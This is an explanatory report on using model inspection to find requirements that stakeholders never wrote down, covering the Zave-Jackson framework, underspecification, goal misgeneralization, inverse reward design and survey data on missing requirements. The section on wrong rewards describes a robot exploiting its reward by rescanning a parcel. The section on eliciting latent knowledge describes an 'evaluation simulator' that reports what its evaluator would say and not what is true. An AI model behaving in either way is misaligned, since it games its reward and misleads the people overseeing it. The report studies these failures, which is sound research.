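# Using model inspection to uncover requirements that stakeholders never wrote down

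## Requirements, specifications and ways to inspect a model

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do. Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to read what a trained model has learned. The two fields developed largely separately, and this report covers their overlap. People who commission a system leave out some of what they want, and when the system learns from data, training determines how it handles the points they omitted. Someone who inspects the trained model may then find a choice that those people would have forbidden if they had thought of it. It is an open question how often this happens, and whether inspecting the model works any better than observing its behavior.

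*Stakeholders* are everyone the system should serve or whom it affects. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of 2023 lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, lists owners, operators and regulators as stakeholders, as well as customers and users. Most of the other terms come from a framework that is older than modern machine learning.

### The formula of Zave and Jackson

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for describing software, built the framework in the 1990s. Zave says they started because basic questions puzzled them, such as what it means to refine a requirement (make it more concrete), and they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these questions better. Their framework separates three kinds of statement that people mix up in everyday talk about "requirements".

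A *requirement* is a condition in the world that stakeholders want the system to bring about or keep true. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example that a lift should come to a floor when someone presses the button there, a requirement that doesn't mention a computer. A *specification* is what the builders receive. For an ordinary program, it describes behaviour at the interface in terms of the few events and states that the machine and the world share, such as a motor switching on or a floor sensor changing state. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world that must be true for a system that meets the specification to satisfy the requirement.

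The lift shows why all three are necessary. The computer can only control the motor and read the sensors, so somebody has to know how these relate to the car's position. According to Jackson, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds when the motor is on and set to "up", the sensor at a floor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below it, and a rising car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts 20 inches, the same program will leave it 11.75 inches above the floor, even though the program contains no errors.

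Zave and Jackson compress this into one line:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Jackson's 1997 paper uses E, for environment, instead of D.) The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts D and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. Programmers can therefore build to S without knowing R or D, but this leaves them badly placed to notice if D is false.

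The formula also separates wishes from facts. R and S express what people want, while D is a claim about how the world is. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* points out that stakeholders can negotiate or weaken a wish, but cannot negotiate a fact about the world.

### An aircraft on a wet runway

The standard illustration concerns reverse thrust, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. It would be dangerous in the air, so software locks it until the aircraft is down. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, credit the example to Jackson. In substance it has four lines:

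- R: the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- D1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives wheel pulses.

By S, permission is given exactly when there are pulses. By D2, there are pulses exactly when the wheels are turning, and by D1, the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Permission is therefore given exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is R.

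On a wet runway, an aircraft can hydroplane, moving along the runway without its wheels turning, which makes D1 false. If the pilot then asks for reverse thrust, the software refuses, as S prescribes. A tester who checked the program against its specification would have passed it. Godfrey and colleagues place the error in the step from requirement to specification, where the developers relied on D1.

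Carnegie Mellon's slides and an older Waterloo set by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) both link this example to Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. Two people died. According to the Polish accident report, in the transcription published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the reversers on that Airbus A320 needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, not turning wheels as in the classroom version. Wheel speed mattered for the wheel brakes, and it offered a second way to release the ground spoilers, the panels on the wing that rise after landing. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

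For the reversers, the failed assumption was that a landed aircraft rests its weight on both legs. The textbook example involves a different sensor but the same kind of fault. The software had to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, but the designers could not sense that directly, so they chose a stand-in that worked on ordinary landings. Jackson reports a similar stand-in from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed an open valve as shut because it tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve rather than the valve itself.

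### What takes the place of S when behaviour is learned

Someone at least wrote down the stand-in used in the aircraft, so a reviewer could have found the line about wheel pulses and objected to it. A learned model has no such line, because its builders supply only examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until it scores well.

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry keeps the formula but changes what goes into it. In Berry's example, the task is to pick out the images that contain a stop sign, and the requirement is to do this as well as a person would. Nobody can write a rule that selects all and only the right images, so S cannot be a description of behaviour in the old sense. Instead, S consists of the measures by which people will judge the model, the values of those measures that they will accept, and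 the training data. D contains the facts needed to show that a model with acceptable scores meets the requirement. These must include the fact that the training data are true and representative of the world in which the model will work.

The acceptable values of recall and precision depend on the use. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain stop signs, and that a model returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it found, is 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 47.5 per cent. If the model's job is to gather pictures for training another system, this may be good enough, because people can remove the wrong images from 400 faster than they could search 1,000. In a driverless car, the same model's false alarms would cause sudden stops in traffic, with other vehicles behind, so the system would be unacceptable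 even though the algorithm, data and scores are the same. Berry concludes that the context has to be part of the specification.

Whether an ordinary program meets its specification S is a question of logic. Berry notes that once S contains data about the world, whether S is true becomes an empirical question. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon, regards the trained model as a kind of specification derived from data. On this view, the learned behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm contains no mistake.

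In this report, a *specification* is the objective, the training data and any written instructions that the builders received. A *specification gap* is a difference between what people specified and what they wanted. The trained model is separate from the specification and usually contains more detail. Suppose every stop sign in the training photographs stands beside a white line painted across the road. A model that detects the sign and a model that detects the line will get the same score. Both fit the specification, so which one the builders get depends on training. A *spurious cue* is a pattern, like the painted line, that predicts the right answer in the training data but that stakeholders would not accept as a reason for it.

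### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

The same looseness is more troubling in systems that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Such an agent can skilfully do something unwanted for two different reasons.

One problem is that somebody wrote the wrong reward. For example, if a delivery robot earned a point each time it scanned a parcel at a customer's door, it might learn to scan one parcel over and over, because the reward counts scans instead of the deliveries its builders wanted.

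The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose the robot gets a point for each parcel it leaves at the correct address, which is what the builders want, but the correct house in the training town always has a red door. In the next town, the robot still avoids the traffic and sets each parcel down neatly, but it does so in front of the nearest red door. The reward was right, but the robot learned to deliver to red doors because doing so had earned the same reward in training.

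Let r\* be the reward that would express what people want and r the reward they wrote. When the reward is wrongly written, r differs from r\*, and an agent can score highly on r while doing badly on r\*. In goal misgeneralization, r and r\* may agree everywhere, but the agent behaves as though its goal were a third function, r′, which agrees with both in the training situations and differs from them elsewhere. This suggests telling the two problems apart by scoring the unwanted behavior with r. The robot that rescans its parcel gets a high score, so the reward is at fault. The robot at the red door scores nothing, which points to goal misgeneralization.

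The word "competent" in the definition excludes cases such as a robot that falls over in the new town, which has failed to generalize at all. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, which is more worrying because a capable agent can do more to achieve it. However, an observer infers the goal from the agent's behavior, and several goals may fit the same behavior.

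In the formula, a wrong reward is a defect in the objective, which is part of S. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the objective is correct. In the robot's case, the false statement is Berry's domain assumption that the training data represent the world. Both problems count as specification gaps, because the data are part of what the builders received. Unlike a wrong reward, goal misgeneralization does not have to involve a requirement that nobody managed to express.

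### What stakeholders know and what they wrote

A proof of D, S ⊢ R covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Godfrey and colleagues illustrate this with a half-serious example. A city wants to charge a dollar for entry to its parks and writes down two requirements: nobody enters without paying, and anyone who has paid may enter. One proposed solution employs fee collectors and an armed park militia with orders to shoot people who try to enter without paying. The specification entails both requirements if the guards obey their orders, shoot straight and, as Godfrey and colleagues note in their slides, shoot only the right people.

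The ban on unpaid entry is a written requirement, so anyone can check a proposal against it. The requirement that the city not kill its visitors is known but unwritten. Officials left it out only because it seemed too obvious to mention, and any of them would state it at once if asked. A good interviewer, or a colleague who reads the plan, can usually bring it out.

A *tacit requirement* is harder to get at because its holder cannot readily put it into words, though they may recognise a violation. Berry's stop signs come close to this, since people identify them easily but cannot write the rule. Carnegie Mellon's slides list reasons why requirements are hard to gather, including that customers don't know what they want until they see it and that they change their minds with a "no, not like that". Asking such people for a list does little good, but showing them something to react to may help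 a lot. Field studies of software projects give some idea of how much knowledge remains tacit.

Finally, there are requirements that nobody has thought of yet. Godfrey and colleagues mention that a flock of geese near a jet engine can make a list of requirements wrong because nobody considered that possibility. Van Lamsweerde gives a subtler example of a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. Until someone notices this connection, no stakeholder has even a tacit view about how air conditioning should affect the handbrake.

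It is debatable whether inspection can "uncover" a requirement that stakeholders form only when they see a particular case, since strictly speaking the requirement did not exist before then. In most examples, however, the requirement follows from a more general wish that stakeholders already had. Drivers want parked cars to stay where they are, but they have not thought of the air conditioner as relevant to that wish. The term *unwritten requirement* covers what stakeholders already want but the specification omits, whether or not they could say it.

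How much credit an inspection method deserves depends on the kind of requirement it uncovers. It should be compared with an hour of good questions if people knew the requirement but forgot to write it down, and with a prototype if the requirement was tacit. Carnegie Mellon's slides recommend showing prototypes to stakeholders and describe a cheap way to do so before any model exists. In this "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a person hidden behind the interface plays the model.

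### Reading a model and testing it

*Model inspection* means reading a model's structure, weights or internal activity, or an explanation computed from them. *Behavioural testing* means judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

Some models need no special tool. An *additive model* makes its prediction by summing separate curves, one for each input variable or pair of variables. A model of house prices might have the form

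price = b + f₁(floor area) + f₂(age of building) + f₃(floor area, age of building)

where b is a constant and training determines the shape of each f. A person can plot f₂ and see what the model does with a building's age across its whole range. The plots are exact, since together they are the model. If f₂ jumps upwards at 100 years, the model really does add money at 100 years, though the plot does not explain why. A decision tree is readable in another way. It asks a series of questions about the input, such as whether the floor area exceeds 80 square metres, and each path from the first question to a prediction is a rule in plain words. Large trees soon become as hard to follow as anything else.

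Neural networks, which are used for most image and language tasks, can't be broken down into separately understandable parts in this way. One way to inspect them is *input attribution*, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, by how much it contributed to a particular output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if that part changed slightly, while others cover the part up and run the model again. For an image, the result is a heat map. It can show that the model relied on a patch of road without showing which feature of the patch mattered, and different methods can give different maps for the same prediction.

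A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, smaller network used to inspect a model's internal activity. At any layer, the model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns to rewrite that list as a combination of a few active features from a large stock, and to rebuild the original list from them. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the number or strength of the active features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language". The same technique works on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. However, the names are guesses from examples, and the rebuilt list never matches the original perfectly.

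Developers often train an existing model further for a particular purpose. Another way to inspect such a model is to compare its weights, internal activity or features before and after the extra training, which narrows the search to what that training changed. This is useful when the concern is only about the specification for that stage. The comparison may miss unwanted behavior that was there from the start, because it will appear in both versions.

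Behavioural testing has clear advantages over all of these. It measures what stakeholders care about, it needs no access to the model's internals, and people who know nothing about neural networks can judge the results. Its weakness is the choice of inputs. Berry observes that whatever the test data check implicitly becomes the requirements, so a test suite tends to reproduce the blind spots of the people who wrote it. Testing the stop-sign detector on more photographs from the same collection would not help, because the painted line is in all of them. Someone has to think of a sign without a line, or drive the car on enough roads to encounter one.

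An inspector can, in principle, find the line without having thought of it first, and some researchers claim more broadly that interpretability is the right response whenever a problem statement is incomplete. The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest, since covering part of an image and running the model again is a small behavioural test. Inspection also still requires knowledge of the world. An engineer who read the classroom aircraft's code would have seen that reverse thrust depended on wheel pulses, but to object, they would also have needed to know that wheels can fail to spin on a wet runway.

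## The argument that inspection can expose missing requirements

The idea that interpretability is a remedy for an incomplete problem statement comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017). They define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, and they accept that many systems can do without it, such as advert selection, where a bad choice does little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers have studied long enough to trust. They argue that interpretability is needed when the *problem formalization* is incomplete, that is, when the people who turned a real problem into an objective and a dataset left something out.

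Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. If several sensors give slightly different positions for a missile, the combined estimate is uncertain, but an engineer can calculate how uncertain and plan accordingly. The same is true of uncertainty caused by a small dataset. But nobody can calculate an error bar for something that is missing from the problem statement. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. More data could make its cholesterol predictions very precise without revealing that patients stop taking the pills.

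Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several ways a system's requirements can be incomplete. Engineers can't list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases occur to nobody in advance. For example, no one set out to build gender-biased word embeddings, but the pattern was in the data and people noticed it afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude only that explanations are one way to make the effects of these gaps visible.

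Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reaches a similar view by asking why people want explanations. The usual measures of a model are calculated only from its predictions and the right answers. If stakeholders still ask for an interpretation, they presumably care about something those measures leave out. Hiring software, for instance, should respect ethics and the law as well as predict productivity, but only productivity is easy to turn into a number to maximise.

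Villamizar and colleagues report Kästner's view that a trained model is a specification derived from data. This view connects explanation to requirements, because if a system's full behaviour exists only in the trained model, reading the model is the nearest thing to reviewing a specification line by line. Villamizar and colleagues therefore think that dealing with problems of explanation is part of a requirements engineer's job.

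Put together, these remarks suggest an argument with five premises, although none of these writers sets it out in this form:

1. The specification leaves several models equally good.
2. Training picks one of them.
3. An inspector can state that choice in terms that a stakeholder can judge.
4. The stakeholder recognises an unacceptable choice.
5. Someone can write the stakeholder's rejection as a general requirement.

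If all five hold, inspection can turn an accident of training into a requirement that was missing from the specification.

### Models with the same score

The best support for premise 1 comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept back for testing. Similarly, the single equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

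One of D'Amour and colleagues' demonstrations is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both pairs fit the early case counts. But if the epidemic continues unchecked, the first pair predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 per cent. In their simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

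Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the starting number for the computer's random choices. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some copies handled pixelation better than others, but their accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting which.

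Another of their experiments measured gender associations, which stakeholders would care about more. They trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are, and checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for other professions and compared the results with the proportion of women in each job. The models agreed with human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at agreement with human ratings would have had no reason to prefer a model that relied less on gender.

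Sometimes the specification leaves no such freedom. Suppose that doctors drew ink around the moles they already suspected, and that photographs of these moles went into the training data. The ink then carries information that the mole itself may not, so a model has to use the ink to get the best score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification because every well-trained model would have the same defect. Premise 1 is false here, but an inspector could still find that the model uses the ink, and a dermatologist could still object. The argument therefore requires only the weaker premise that an unwanted model can satisfy the specification.

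### Two inputs that are always equal

A small example shows how training makes the choice. An employer wants a model that sets pay from two inputs: x₁, a person's years of work experience, and x₂, the years since they left school. Everyone in the training data went straight from school to work and never took a break, so x₁ and x₂ are equal for every person. In the old records, each person's pay points equal their years of experience. The model is

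ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where ŷ is the predicted number of points and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. Since both inputs have the same value x in the training data, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x, and the average squared error is

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² × (average of x²)

This is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. For example, we could put all the weight on experience, put it all on years since school, or even choose w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2.

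Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Here the error depends only on the sum of the weights, so both weights move by the same amount and their difference never changes. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If w₁ starts at 0.8 and w₂ at 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. The even split is also the solution with the smallest value of w₁² + w₂², and D'Amour and colleagues use the same property of gradient descent in a theoretical analysis of much larger models. Premise 2 is true here, but the employer's wishes did not influence the final weights.

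An applicant who left school ten years ago and spent five of those years raising children would get 5 points from a model that uses only experience, 10 from one that uses only years since school (x₂), and 7.5 from one that splits the weight evenly. The employer may be willing to pay for experience but not for age, and x₂ closely tracks age. Anyone who reads the weights can see the 0.5 on x₂ before such a person applies. As with the painted line beside the stop signs, a tester would first need an example in which the two inputs differ.

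A team can look for such cases without opening the model by training several copies and seeing where their outputs differ. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a second, larger type of image classifier. Pairs of copies differed 9.4 per cent of the time on standard test images, but 25.3 per cent on photographs of the same kinds of object in varied settings. A team could show stakeholders the cases where the copies differ and ask what the right answer is. However, this method needs new inputs, and it would fail in the pay example if every training run started with both weights at 0, because the copies would all split the weights evenly and give 7.5 points.

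### From a weight to a requirement

Premise 3 looks easy in the pay example because the model has only two inputs, both with plain names. Lipton warns that simple types of model are not always readable. A linear model with a very large number of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A plain statement can also mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on the model's other inputs. If frail people are more likely to get the vaccine and the model has no input for old age or weak immunity, the vaccination input partly reflects frailty. A stakeholder who saw the weight might wrongly conclude that the model treats vaccines as harmful and ask for the wrong correction.

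The epidemic forecast supports premises 3 and 4 better. A doctor who knew nothing about curve fitting could look at D = 2 and object that patients stay infectious for much longer than that. D'Amour and colleagues note that forecasters who advise governments restrict their models with such outside evidence, including data on how the virus behaves in patients. This works because D stands for something doctors know about from other sources, which is true of few of the numbers inside a neural network.

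Even an accurate reading of a model may not be enough for a sound judgement. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, discusses the philosopher Sullivan's argument that the main obstacle to learning from a model is often *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the thing it describes, rather than the model's opacity. The employer can read the weight on x₂ exactly and still not know whether years since school predict anything useful about a person's work. The best-known success of inspection, involving a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk, depended on doctors who knew why those patients had done well.

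Premise 5 matters because a correction to one model does not last. The employer could set w₂ to 0, but the next version might have an input for the number of previous jobs, which also rises with age. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained by the same procedure can rely on different shortcuts when only the random seed differs, so retraining can introduce a new problem even if the inputs stay the same. A requirement has to cover these cases, and it might be that two applicants with the same experience must receive the same pay whatever their ages.

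Once somebody has written that sentence, they can enforce it with a behavioural test that varies x₂, keeps x₁ fixed and checks that the prediction stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a *contract* and recommend explicit tests for any required behaviour that ordinary evaluation does not guarantee. They do not propose reading the model. Inspection is then useful for suggesting what to test, and the tests check whether the model meets the requirement.

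One rejection can also support several different requirements. An employer who dislikes the weight on x₂ may object to any effect of age on pay, may object only to an effect that current experience does not justify, or may just think that people who took time off should not gain from it. These objections have different consequences for other applicants. Somebody has to ask the employer which one they mean, because the model cannot show this. Experiments would have to measure how well people do this and how well they recognise a bad choice.

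### Unwanted reliance and omission

The problem so far has been *unwanted reliance*, in which a model uses something that stakeholders would forbid. An *omission* is something the model ignores but stakeholders would insist on. The employer may also think that night work deserves extra pay. If the records have no column for shifts, the model has no weight for night work, so there is nothing to inspect. Someone might notice that shifts are missing from the list of inputs, but they could have done that before anyone trained the model.

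Having the column helps little if everybody in the records worked days. The input x₃ is then always 0, so its weight w₃ doesn't affect the error and stays at its starting value. An inspector who finds w₃ = 0 might mistake that starting value for a decision that night work is worth nothing. With a random start, w₃ could just as well be 0.3.

Another line of research deals with omissions directly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice does not expect lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and takes into account the environment she had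 in mind when she wrote it.

As before, r is the written reward and r\* the one that would express what Alice wants. The method assumes that

P(r | r\*) ∝ exp(β · V(r, r\*))

where V(r, r\*) is the average true reward, measured by r\*, that a robot following r would earn in the training environment. The number β (unrelated to the infection rate) reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she would like in the places she considered. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from r to a probability for each candidate r\*.

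Candidates that differ only in the value they assign to lava produce the same behaviour in training, which had no lava, so Alice's choice of r is no evidence for one over another. Suppose three equally likely candidates assign a lava square values of −10, 0 and +10. A shortcut over one lava square is worth 5 plus the value of the lava, and a detour is worth 3. The robot plans for the worst candidate, under which the shortcut is worth −5, so it takes the detour.

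Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Their robot avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally would cross. A harder version had no lava indicator and described each square with 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The robot still did well when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which had only the labels dirt, grass and target and sometimes labelled lava as the target.

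The same method handles a version of the pay example where a robot moves between squares. The robot has two sensors that agree on every square in training, but one reads a lava square as the target and the other reads it as grass. Alice's reward would have worked equally well with either sensor, so the robot cannot tell which one she meant, and it heads for a target on which both agree.

The drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. The candidate rewards must also include something close to the true reward, so the method could not have found the missing night shifts in a payroll with no record of them. As a next step, the researchers suggest that the robot ask the designer about cases where it is unsure. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the method by letting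 designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining the rewards, which makes the designers' work easier.

Inverse reward design requires a record of the situations the designer considered, and it finds cases where the designer's instructions don't determine what to do. It does not involve reading a trained network, and it seems more promising than inspection for finding omissions.

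### Whether interpretability is the right aim

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem" to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can assess whether a technical property captures it. Part of the difficulty is that explaining what caused an output is different from justifying it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan compares giving a causal account to answering a question about one's reasons by describing how one's neurons are firing.

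This is a serious problem for premise 3 when the model is a neural network. A list of active units accurately describes what happened inside the network, but an employer cannot approve or reject it. In the pay example, the weight on x₂ happens to be both the cause of the extra points and what the employer wants to know about. The argument for inspection needs a match like this between the cause and the employer's question, and a method has to establish it for each kind of model.

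Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve these ends, and people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. An employer worried about age discrimination could simply compare the model's predictions for older and younger applicants with the same experience.

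Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too hasty. Interpretability might have value in itself, and even if it doesn't, it could be a useful means to many ends, as money is in daily life. The comparison fits unwritten requirements fairly well, since people carry money partly because they don't know in advance what they will need to buy. Krishnan's advice to pursue the ends directly works only for ends that somebody has already named. An employer who has never thought about age would not run a comparison by age. Krishnan's point still stands for requirements that people can name, because a direct test is likely to take less work and be easier to trust. Krishnan also says that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

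### Requirements that people could have written first

A more practical objection is that many missing requirements were never hard to find. In their self-described manifesto, *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that unintended behaviour amounts to violating some requirement, which developers may know before they collect any data. They want developers to write requirements at the start and use them at every stage, including building the dataset.

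One example is a dataset of 22 driving videos that models must label, with 41 possible labels and 243 written rules about which combinations make sense. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. At least 89 per cent of the predictions from six leading models broke one or more rules, whatever confidence level the researchers required for accepting a label. Even the training labels broke some rules, such as the one against labelling a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

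In the other example, models predicted a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five, since the longer period includes the shorter. But each period had a separate model, and nothing made their predictions consistent. With logistic regression and random forests, two relatively simple methods, about 20 per cent of patients had at least one impossible drop in predicted risk. With neural networks and XGBoost, the figure was over 99 per cent. Random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest accuracy score at five years, so choosing the model with the best score would not have solved the problem.

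Giunchiglia and colleagues found all these violations by checking outputs against written rules, without looking inside a model. Inspection would deserve little credit for uncovering requirements like these. But the examples do not show how many requirements are of this kind, because Giunchiglia and colleagues chose cases in which the rule was already known. A rule also looks more obvious once someone has written it down. The manifesto accepts that developers discover some requirements during development, so it treats writing requirements as a repeated process. Work on putting the advice into practice is unfinished. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) observes that the field lacks a systematic process for working out machine-learning requirements from stakeholders' needs, and proposes a framework for doing so.

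### Asking the model instead of reading it

If training could ensure that a network answers honestly, asking it questions might replace much of the work of inspecting it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad way of training for honesty cannot guarantee it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report accurately what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe.

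Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer provides the labels, and the training code is simple enough that the engineer is always right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both policies get perfect scores in training, but they differ when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*.

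Their general result, Lemma 1, concerns training situations in which the same behaviour is best for two different goals. If the training method might return any system that performs optimally in those situations, it might return one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, and it resembles the pay example with goals in place of weights. Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, the method may produce an evaluation simulator. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn. In that case, under some technical conditions, a fully capable system is certain to be an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward.

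Theorem 5.2 assumes that training does not favour any system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some. In the pay example, gradient descent from zero always gives the even split, although any weights that sum to 1 would perform as well. If training favoured honest systems in a similar way, the theorem would not apply. Nobody has shown that it does, and, as the even split shows, the system that training consistently favours need not be the one stakeholders would choose. The theorem also shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

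Friedl and colleagues also assume, in the developers' favour, that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables and that every question is about the value of one of those variables. Questions about why a system made a decision fall outside this framework, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy.

Friedl and colleagues assume that feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, and this is the restriction that matters most for the case for inspection. They leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work, so their result gives a reason to try inspection but doesn't show that it would succeed. An inspector of the code-checking system would have to distinguish "this code is correct" from "the engineer would call this code correct", using examples on which the two always agree. An inspector can make this kind of distinction in the pay model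 because its two inputs have separate, labelled weights even when their values are the same. A large network may not represent the two ideas separately, and if it does, those representations are unlabelled.

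## What studies of software projects show about unstated requirements

How much model inspection could add depends on how many requirements projects leave unwritten and why. Most research on both questions concerns ordinary software rather than learned models.

### What practitioners report

In 2014 and 2015, researchers in ten countries surveyed software companies about their problems with requirements. They invited one representative from each company, or from each independent unit of a large one, and 228 completed the questionnaire. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 109 of them, or 48 per cent, put "incomplete and/or hidden requirements" among their five most critical problems from a list of 21. This was the most common choice, followed by poor communication between the team and the customer, at 41 per cent.

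Agile companies chose this problem about as often as companies that planned their projects in advance, even though agile teams deliver software in short cycles and get frequent feedback from customers. Among companies that gave their size and method, 44 of the 91 agile ones chose it (48 per cent), as did 23 of the 45 that planned in advance (51 per cent). The comparison is rough, because the researchers could not check whether a company that ticked the name of an agile method worked that way.

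The respondents gave 91 causes for incomplete or hidden requirements, and none made up more than about 9 per cent of the answers. The two most common were weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people who gather requirements. Others included time pressure, poor techniques for gathering requirements, and stakeholders without a clear view of their own business. When they explained requirements problems in general, 20 companies wrote that the customer did not know what they wanted. Most of these answers suggest that projects need better-trained analysts with more time. However, respondents can notice an inexperienced colleague more easily than a requirement a customer never expressed, so the answers may understate the role of tacit requirements.

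The consequences respondents mentioned most often were late delivery, rework after implementation and poor quality. Of the 109 companies, 43 (39 per cent) called the problem a major cause of project failure, compared with 51 per cent of the companies that complained of "moving targets", meaning goals or requirements that keep changing.

All these figures describe opinions about companies, and nobody counted the missing requirements. The questionnaire combined incomplete and hidden requirements in one option, so readers cannot tell which requirements people forgot to write down and which they could not express. A company that never discovered its missing requirements would have had no reason to choose that option. Méndez Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that surveys reveal only perceptions, and want interviews and case studies to support the survey findings.

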